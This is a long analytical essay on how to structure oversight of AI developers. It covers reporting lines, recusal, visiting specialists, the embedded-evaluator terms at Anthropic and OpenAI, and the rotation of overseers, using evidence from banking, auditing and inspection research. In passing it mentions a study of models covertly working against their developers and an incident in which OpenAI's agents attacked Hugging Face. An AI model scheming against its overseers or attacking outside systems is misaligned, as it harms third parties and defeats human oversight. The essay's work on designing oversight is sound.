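An organisation should first settle who sees an overseer's findings and who decides her career. At the review desk's company, a reviewer could sit with the engineers who maintain the AI agents, but the head of engineering should not write her appraisal or edit her reports. The New York Fed's examiners worked for a separate organisation from the banks they examined, but their findings still became weaker as they passed up through management. A separate reporting line should therefore also carry the overseer's original wording to the principal. Her managers could attach their disagreements but not delete or rewrite her findings. Without such a rule, even an independent committee may hear only the agreed version. At the time of the hearing, the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors was reviewing whether its new committee received all the information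 it needed.

Moving an overseer's office away from the people she watches can reduce social pressure, but she also sees less. If the insider at the contractor moved out and saw 65% of failures instead of 80%, she would have to report more than 86% of those she saw, up from 70%, for the move to increase the total reported. If she kept a desk there two days a week and still saw 75% of failures, reporting 75% of those would be enough. She could attend meetings and interview engineers on those days and write up her findings elsewhere. AI overseers lose less by working at a distance than factory inspectors do, because they can read transcripts and code from anywhere. They would still miss conversations about problems that never reached the logs.

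Spending more time at the overseer's own headquarters gives examiners support from colleagues who do not depend on the bank's goodwill. It is not an improvement, though, if managers there weaken findings, because examiners then face pressure from those managers instead of from the bank.

Overseers should recuse themselves from cases that involve friends or family, which means handing those cases to a colleague. Before starting work, an overseer could give someone outside the team a list of her relatives, close friends, housemates and recent managers at the developer. She would then stay out of any examination of their work and add to the list if a new relationship began. The rule has to be fairly narrow because, in a field as small as AI safety, excluding everyone with an acquaintance at the developer could leave nobody with the right skills.

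Recusal also requires a colleague who does not have the same tie. If all five members of a team used to work for the developer, they may all be friends with the same manager. Xu and colleagues' finding about officers who served alongside others from their home state is another reason to mix backgrounds within a team, though it concerns civil servants in corrupt states and may not apply elsewhere. A team might include two former employees of the developer who know its systems and three people who have never worked there.

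Job offers need their own rule, because they can affect an overseer who has no friends at the developer. She should report any discussion of a job there at once and stop examining the developer until the discussion ends. Ties between colleagues can also matter after one of them leaves. A former New York Fed examiner discussed at the Senate hearing had gone to work for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from an old colleague. A recusal list should therefore include former teammates who now work for the developer.

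Visiting specialists can look for what a resident team has missed or kept quiet. The Federal Reserve does something similar when it reviews the same issue at several banks, so that examiners from different teams can compare findings. In the contractor example, suppose a visitor sees 30% of failures, all of which the insider also sees, and reports 95% of those she sees. If her reports do not depend on the insider's, the two together report about 12.9 failures a year, compared with 11.2 for the insider alone. The gain is proportionally much larger for serious failures, which the insider often keeps to herself. Reports of these roughly double, from 0.8 to about 1.7 a year.

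Visitors also need some power to make others act on their advice. In 2009, experts from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination of a unit at JPMorgan. The New York Fed did not do one, which Dudley attributed to limited staff and more urgent work after the crisis. In 2012, the unit's "London Whale" trades lost the bank almost $6 billion. An examination might not have prevented the loss, and the New York Fed could not examine everything. But a principal could require the resident team to explain in writing, by a fixed date, any decision to decline a visitor's recommendation, and could pay for extra staff if the only reason was a lack of time.

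## The terms given to evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR's staff now work in Anthropic's offices, as the New York Fed's examiners did in banks. But banks must admit their examiners, whereas no law required Anthropic to admit METR, or OpenAI to admit the four organisations it chose in November 2026. What these evaluators can see and publish therefore depends mostly on what each company agreed to.

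### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on other developers to admit evaluators too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for OpenAI. Altman described this as "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

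That phrase can mean many things, because employees' access varies. A safety researcher can open training data that a salesperson cannot, though both can usually message anyone in the company. The phrase describes what an evaluator may see but doesn't specify what she may report. An evaluator with exactly an employee's rights could publish very little, because employees owe their employer confidentiality.

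The White House accord that both companies signed later that month commits them to less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the signatories "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could do that without giving anyone employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge.

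Even so, both companies now offer evaluators much better terms than they did in the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model remotely and under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared. Publication was still the hardest point to negotiate in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more open, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

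METR set out its own demands on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about limits on access and about any information removed from an evaluator's report before publication. Mother Jones reports that METR also said that month that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

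### METR's team at Anthropic

The next day, Anthropic announced three tiers of access:

- First tier: evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Second tier: evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public.
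- Third tier: evaluators get employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This should help METR recognize problems in the material it can see, because an engineer can explain why a strange log entry matters.

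News accounts disagree about how the exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture work. According to CNA, METR cannot see this material at all, while UA.News lists it as material that Anthropic may ask METR to remove from its reports. An evaluator with no access to customer records might never discover that an agent had harmed customers, whereas one who could read the records but not publish them might discover the harm and could report it without naming anyone.

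Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. An unreasonable redaction could therefore embarrass Anthropic, which gives the company some reason to redact sparingly.

The first tier has no such protection. Suppose ten first-tier evaluators review the contractor that supplies the review desk's AI agents, and four of them reach critical conclusions. If the contractor approves all six favourable reports but only two of the critical ones, readers see eight reports, of which 25% are critical, compared with 40% of all the reports written. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed a review, and SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous risk report. But someone who reads an approved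 review cannot know how many others the developer rejected.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. An evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier also has a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic, which decides on the promotion. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the criteria for each tier in advance and basing them on security and competence.

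### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff had worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

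Inside access allowed METR to check what Anthropic had told the public. The system card for Anthropic's model Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate on a similar measure was 1.9 times, and was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In a more damaging check, METR used its access to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, which nobody could have done from outside the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

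The public cannot check METR's work in the same way. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR admits readers must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop rapid progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

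Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

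The safety argument is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company could probably do so at another. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and they came weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more. In Anthropic's favour, the published report kept some unwelcome conclusions, including the one about Anthropic's own risk report. The company seems to have removed evidence but not the findings it would have liked least, though nobody outside can judge whether the missing evidence would make those findings look stronger or weaker.

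A second evaluator could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and then state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This would check the first evaluator's work without requiring Anthropic to reveal its methods to competitors.

The November report is a poor guide to how the third tier will work. McCandlish says METR's project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from that report, whereas the October terms let it redact only narrow categories. It could still remove much of the technical evidence if it interprets "model architecture" broadly. METR's first report under the new terms should show how much difference they make.

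### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations, which it calls assessors, have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
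- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal computations to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some results.

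Depending on the task, the assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR had much less access in June. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a subject METR can report on at Anthropic. For example, they might not ask whether a manager ignored a warning about a model.

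#### Talking to employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about her manager would probably stay quiet if she knew OpenAI would hear that she had come forward.

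Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's published descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context to Apollo and Transluce but not to the other two. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

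Slack is probably more useful to evaluators for finding out what to investigate than for proving anything. Anthropic employees' answers to informal Slack polls suggested that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, in its work at Anthropic, treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. But if several engineers complain on Slack that a monitoring tool keeps failing, an evaluator can check the tool's records.

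Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because a casual remark can be wrong and OpenAI must stand behind a statement it confirms. How much the rule can keep from readers depends on how much the assessor learns only from conversation. Suppose the insider at the contractor, who sees 16 of its 20 yearly failures, knows about five of those 16 only because somebody told her. The contractor confirms two, and she finds proof of a third in its records. She can then publish 14 failures and disclose that the contractor refused to confirm two statements, but not whether those statements concerned late paperwork or a cover-up.

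#### Publishing the results

Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, though it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Confidential evidence will often be unfavourable too, so disputes will probably be about OpenAI's real reason for a request. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions.

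Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. OpenAI receives the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce calls this a restriction on its editorial control, so it probably cannot ignore a request. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

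The same agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because data on unreleased models raised METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and Transluce would have to leave a comparable result out of its public report. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce's report rate therefore depends on whether the principal is the board or the public. If four of ten problems it found concerned internal-only models, it could report all ten to the committee but at most six to the public.

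Transluce can also ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce has secured the right to publicise refusals and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the principles the company announced in September. The protocols it announced in November include "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, such as a way around a model's safeguards. It makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI broke one of its own rules, because publishing that finding endangers nobody and delay mostly helps the company. A contract could set a time limit on the delay for exploitable flaws and let evaluators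 publish rule violations immediately.

### The terms side by side

METR's October requests are a convenient standard, although METR is an interested party. The last column gives the factor in the chance that a failure reaches the principal.

| Term | What METR asked for | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Ideally, those open to an employee who studies similar questions | Roughly those open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, code, data and records, but no Slack | Access |
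| Subject | For alignment, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed questions about models and safeguards | Access |
| Contact with staff | Private interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved | Access, noticing |
| Use of what staff say | Openness about limits | No veto over findings | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Reporting |
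| Publication | Timely | No approval needed | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Reporting |
| Redactions | Openness about them | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, with an explanation of the effect | Reporting |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to these requests than OpenAI's do, especially on access, but Anthropic gives those terms to only one evaluator. Its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's Faculty, which Anthropic pays, are at an early stage and give evaluators narrower rights. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows more freedom to publish than SecureBio's with Anthropic, because Apollo does not need the developer's permission.

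OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also see the programme as a step back from the pledge. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on external assurance, says that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking key safety claims. That may be true, but an evaluator with an employee's access could also find out which claims OpenAI had neglected to make.

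OpenAI also says that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, since a company might want to test its security arrangements before opening more of its systems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. If OpenAI still withholds Slack and chooses the assessors' contacts then, it will be harder to justify those limits on the grounds that this is a first attempt.

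### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He says METR's team will have as much to read as an employee does, so it could spend most of its time keeping up with documents instead of designing its own tests. He wants Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable. Krell's industry sells audits, but six people is a small team for that much reading.

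At the review desk's pace of 200 transcripts per person a week, six people could read about 20,000 in four months if they did nothing else. If a kind of failure occurs once in 5,000 transcripts, they would come across about four examples and, if attentive, notice about three. A small team therefore has to choose its material carefully or use AI to search it.

Both methods can miss things. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had only six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An evaluation team that relies on AI like this could plant known failures in the material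 and measure how many its tools find, because a search that finds nothing might only mean that the tools missed what was there.

The evaluators also have limited time. Transluce has six weeks, which is more than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard mentions as a common minimum, but the period begins in early December and includes the end-of-year holidays. METR spent about 11 weeks on a single question at Anthropic and was still unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

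### What evaluators still need from developers

Like METR, Transluce is taking no payment for its assessment, but both still rely on the companies for other things. OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, devices and office space, which an evaluator can hardly do without if the model cannot leave the building. METR's dependence goes further. It says it uses significant free tokens, meaning free use of the companies' models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to that developer. In the earlier calculation of what an evaluator loses by being honest, free tokens belong in V, the future benefit that a critical report puts at risk. METR could reduce V by paying for the models it uses in other research, though this would cost its donors more.

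METR has tried to limit its other ties. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, and its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This partly answers critics who object to its links with Anthropic's staff. The donation ban stops employees from buying influence but doesn't address friendships, which may grow now that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Recusal rules would help manage conflicts of interest that arise from these friendships.

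OpenAI has its own conflict-of-interest rules, including disclosures and "cool-off periods". It can also screen Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, because it has the power to approve assessors' staff. Some screening is necessary when people will handle a company's most valuable secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to exclude a persistent critic, citing confidentiality, and colleagues who want a place on the next team might become more cautious. OpenAI could explain each rejection to the Safety and Security Committee, which already hears disputes about access, and Transluce could publish the number of people OpenAI rejected.

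## When to rotate overseers

The six METR employees in Anthropic's offices will probably understand the company better and make more friends there every month. Organisations often limit such ties through rotation, which means replacing an overseer after a set time. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) explains that agencies use rotation to prevent "cognitive capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook without realising it.

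Rotation can help by giving an overseer and a developer less time to trade favours. It also brings in someone who has not yet got used to the system's oddities. An overseer who expects a successor also has a reason to report a problem before the successor finds it. But each newcomer starts without her predecessor's knowledge, which the research on local ties suggests can be valuable.

### Bribery between strangers

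In 1998, the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could send up to 9 talers, an experimental currency, to a participant playing an official, who received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 talers. Anyone who gave or accepted a bribe had a 0.3% chance of losing all their earnings.

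In a single round, a selfish official would take the money and still choose the honest option, so a selfish firm would send nothing. But when the same two people played all 30 rounds together, firms sent an average of 2.93 talers a round and officials made the corrupt decision 43.3% of the time. When a random draw gave everyone a new partner each round, the average bribe fell to 1.65 talers and corrupt decisions fell to 14.3%. Officials who received a bribe were also less likely to make the corrupt decision in return.

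The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with different participants, so some of the difference could reflect who took part. Rotation was also unrealistically frequent, and it cost nothing because officials needed no knowledge to choose between two options. Abbink notes that real rotation requires more training and perhaps higher salaries for staff who can do several jobs.

In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than it affected the people who bribe them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports a similar comparison in the two countries. Officials in both returned fewer favours to strangers than to regular partners, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), officials had committed to reciprocate any bribe they accepted.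 Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

An evaluator is more likely to soften a finding in return for easier access than for cash, but that exchange also depends on trust, so it should be harder to arrange with an evaluator who will leave soon.

### New and returning inspectors

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that when a new inspector took over a Florida restaurant, she reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on her second visit. This estimate adjusts for some inspectors being stricter than others. Jin and Lee think the most likely reason for the difference is that inspectors pay more attention the first time they visit a restaurant.

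Familiarity may have more serious effects in factories that make medical devices. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied seven years of inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a later product recall was 21% higher after her second visit and 57% higher after her third. Inspection results also predicted recalls less reliably when the investigator knew the plant.

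The data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, which published the study. Only 171 of the inspections were third visits, so the figure for third visits is less certain than the total suggests.

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent familiar ones back to plants that were already in trouble. The study adjusted for each plant's recent recalls and other characteristics, and found a similar pattern in routine inspections alone, but neither step rules out that possibility. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. That would be very cheap, but the estimate assumes that familiarity causes the whole difference.

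Investigators who rotate out of a plant may be able to return after a colleague has inspected it. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* separates consecutive visits by the same investigator from returns after a colleague's visit. Each additional consecutive visit was associated with a recall risk about 22% higher, and each return with a risk about 40% lower. Perhaps the returning investigator still knew the plant, while the colleague's visit had kept its managers careful. Only 423 inspections were returns, so the evidence for alternating investigators is promising but limited.

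### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence that people report more honestly when they expect a successor comes from a multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed the bank's relationship with several companies and rated their risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that nobody manage the same company for more than three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared the officers' ratings with those other banks gave the same companies.

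Over the first two years, the officers' ratings became too optimistic and predicted defaults less accurately. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when rotation was close, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

The same improvement appeared when the officer ended up keeping the company, so it came from expecting a successor rather than from the successor's work. Ratings that a computer produced from financial data showed no such pattern, so the companies themselves probably had not changed.

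The officers' careers help explain their behaviour. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. If her successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. Bad news that a new officer reported in her first six months did not hurt her career, because nobody could blame her for it. New officers did not seem to invent problems, since their ratings predicted defaults about as well as those of the officers they replaced.

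Expecting a successor made no difference to the oldest quarter of loan officers, whose reputations were probably secure. The effect was strongest among officers who had arranged the most loans and so had the most to hide. An evaluator who only observes has less to hide than a loan officer, but she has more to hide if she helps design a safeguard or realises that she missed a failure months ago.

The prospect of a successor deters poor work only if the principal can tell who was responsible for a problem. In *Costs of Job Rotation* (2020), Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri studied another mandatory rotation of loan officers and found that it can harm performance. When information is too subjective for managers to verify, they can't tell whether the old or the new officer is to blame for problems with a job they both handled, so both can shirk. Many AI investigations carry the same risk. If an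 evaluator suspects that a model hides its intentions but leaves before she can test this, her successor may drop the question without anyone noticing. A dated log of open questions would record who was responsible for each one and what they did about it.

### Rotating audit partners and audit firms

In financial auditing, a company can rotate the partner who leads its audit or change the whole audit firm. The United States requires lead partners to rotate after five years but does not require companies to change firms. The EU requires both for banks, insurers and listed companies. The normal limit for an audit firm is ten years, though member states can allow longer if the company invites competing bids or uses two firms jointly.

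Much of the evidence on rotating audit partners comes from China, where researchers can sometimes see the corrections auditors demanded before a company published its accounts. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used these corrections to measure audit quality and found better audits in the years just before and after a rotation. Departing partners may take more care because they expect a successor, and new partners may notice problems their predecessors missed.

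Rotation does not improve audits everywhere. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 listed Chinese companies and found that audit quality improved in the three years after a rotation. The gains were largest in provinces with weak legal systems and many competing audit firms. Rotation made no difference in provinces with more developed legal systems, possibly because good courts already give auditors enough reason to be careful.

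China lets an audit partner return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably, and that companies were more likely to get their old partner back if the interim auditor had demanded larger corrections. Alternating AI evaluators carries a similar risk if developers can ask for a familiar one, because they may use that right to replace a strict evaluator. The FDA, by contrast, chose which investigator returned to a plant.

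Studies of rotating audit partners cannot show whether rotating audit firms is worthwhile. The new partner's firm still wants to keep the client, so a critical report puts the same future profit at risk. If the law forces the firm to leave next year, it has almost no future profit from that client to lose, but its replacement has to learn everything about the client from the files.

### How long an overseer should stay

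A simple calculation shows how to weigh lost knowledge against growing ties. Suppose the company that runs the review desk places an overseer at the contractor that supplies its AI agents. In her first days she notices 60% of what a fully experienced overseer would. Her skill rises quickly and then levels off, while her report rate falls by one percentage point a month as she makes friends:

skill after t months = 1 − 0.4e^(−t/3)

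report rate after t months = 1 − 0.01t

Her skill reaches 85% after three months and 98% after nine. Her report rate falls to 70% after 30 months, the same rate as the insider in the earlier example. Multiplying her skill by her report rate gives her performance relative to an experienced overseer who reports everything. It peaks at about 89% in the eighth month. Replacing her then would be a mistake, because her successor would start at 60%.

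The company should instead choose the tenure T with the highest average performance from the first day to the last:

average(T) = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − 0.4e^(−t/3)) × (1 − 0.01t) dt

For tenures of a year or more, average performance is very close to 1 − 0.005T − 1.16/T, where T is the tenure in months. The 0.005T is the average loss from unreported failures, which grows with tenure. The 1.16/T is the loss from learning, which shrinks as it spreads over more months. Their sum is smallest when T = √(1.16 ÷ 0.005), or about 15 months, and average performance is then about 85%.

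The answer moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Best tenure | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 85% |
| Learning takes twice as long | 20 months | 79% |
| The report rate falls twice as fast | 10 months | 79% |
| The report rate falls half as fast | 22 months | 89% |
| Newcomers start at 80% of full skill | 10 months | 89% |
| The post stays empty for a month at each handover | 20 months | 80% |
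| She reports everything in her last six months | 16 months | 90% |
| A new AI system every six months makes her knowledge useless | 6 months | 80% |

Rotating overseers somewhat too early or too late lowers performance only slightly. In the original example, average performance is still 83% with a tenure of nine months or 24 months. It is much lower for very short stays, at 76% over four months, the length of Apollo's engagement at OpenAI, and 68% over Transluce's six weeks. Evaluators on such short visits need help learning the system more than they need rotation.

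The row about the overseer's last six months applies the Argentine result. If expecting a successor makes her fully honest in those months, the best length of tenure barely changes, but average performance rises by about five percentage points. Ensuring that a successor will check her work could therefore matter more than choosing the ideal rotation date.

All these rates are made up, but a company could estimate its own. It could seed failures to measure how catch rates change with months in the post, and compare overseers' logs with their final reports to estimate roughly how report rates change. One person's results would be too noisy, so the company should pool them across overseers.

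Much longer limits can also make sense. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It has long limited each inspector to seven years at one site, and it bars them from owning shares in the companies they regulate. The formula gives a limit of about seven years if learning takes four times as long as in the example and the report rate falls by only 0.13 percentage points a month. Slow learning is plausible for something as complicated as a reactor. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful for years.

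### Rotating AI evaluators

AI systems change much faster than reactors. If a new model outdates most of what an evaluator knows, replacing her when it is released loses little, because anyone in the post would have to learn the new model. Other knowledge lasts longer, such as how to search the developer's records or which team maintains its monitoring. The best tenure for an embedded evaluator is therefore probably between the six months in the table's last row and the 15 months in its first.

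Few organisations are qualified, so with frequent rotation each would soon return to the same developer, which is a reason for longer stays. Alternating them might still help, as it seemed to at medical device plants, provided that the developer does not choose which one returns.

Preventing evaluators from carrying secrets to a rival is harder. Developers could require a break between postings, but if evaluators spent 15 months at each developer and then took a six-month break, they would be away from embedded work 29% of the time. Keeping six people in place would then take eight or nine specialists. Evaluators could use the break to study published models or improve their tests, but someone would have to pay for that time.

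An evaluation team can avoid much of this by rotating something smaller than the whole organisation:

| What changes | What it interrupts | What carries over | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Her friendships and habits | Her colleagues' knowledge | She may be the only expert on a topic |
| The whole team | Assumptions the team shares | The organisation's methods and files | Everyone is inexperienced at once |
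| The organisation | Its hope of renewing the contract | Only the written record | Few replacements, and more outsiders learn the developer's secrets |
| The topic each person examines | Ties to one group of engineers | Access, security clearance and general knowledge of the developer | Ties to the rest of the company remain |

Changing topics is the least disruptive option. An evaluator might study a developer's training runs for ten months and then its internal monitoring, while a colleague does the reverse. Each would find what the other had missed, and no secrets would leave the company. Because they already know the developer, they might start the new topic at 80% of full skill instead of 60%, which in the example makes ten months the best interval. But the calculation assumes that giving an evaluator a new topic restores honesty as fully as replacing her would, which is too optimistic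 if she still eats lunch with the same people.

Changing the organisation is the only option in the table that removes the hope of a renewed contract, but it also loses the most knowledge. A developer could change organisations only at long intervals, and change topics and people more often in between. An overlap of a few weeks would let the old organisation explain its files to the new one. The principal should also hear from the new organisation separately, in case the old one plays down its unfinished work.

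Rotation is much easier at a review desk, where software can send each transcript to a random reviewer. Reviewers keep their jobs, but nobody reviews the same engineering team's agents every week. This is close to the random matching in Abbink's experiment. Random assignment loses little knowledge if every reviewer already understands all the agents, but it would be a poor idea if some agents took months to learn.

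### Staggered and unpredictable dates

A team should stagger its replacements. If METR wanted its six people at Anthropic to stay 15 months each, it could replace one every ten or eleven weeks. The newcomer could then learn from five colleagues who already know the company. She might also learn to overlook the same things they do, so she should write down her first impressions before they tell her what they consider normal.

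If the rotation date is fixed, overseers may be most honest near the end of their tenure. In Argentina, ratings were least informative around the end of the second year, when rotation was still a year away. An unpredictable date would make an overseer expect a successor sooner, though no study here tested one. A crude method would be to give her the same chance of leaving every month, but with an average stay of 15 months, about 19% of overseers would leave within three months and about 13% would stay more than 30 months. Drawing a secret date between 12 and 18 months avoids both extremes and barely lowers average performance. Overseers with families may still need several months' notice, especially if the next post is in another city.

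Surprise checks can have some of the same effect as rotation without permanently reassigning anyone. A colleague could take over an overseer's cases for one unannounced week and re-examine a sample of those she has closed. Permanent successors could also re-examine a sample in their first month, when reporting problems would hurt them least. Both checks depend on old transcripts and test results, so the evaluation contract should require the developer to keep these for some months after each handover.

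The principal should also decide in advance how to treat an overseer who admits an old mistake. If she would lose as much by admitting it as she would if her successor exposed it, she may as well stay quiet and hope it isn't found. A much lighter penalty for admitting it before the handover would give her a reason to speak.

The developer should have no say in when evaluators rotate. A developer that could call for early rotation could use it to remove an evaluator who was about to publish something damaging. The principal could set a minimum stay as well as a maximum, and let an evaluator finish any open investigation before leaving.

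## How several reviewers affect one another

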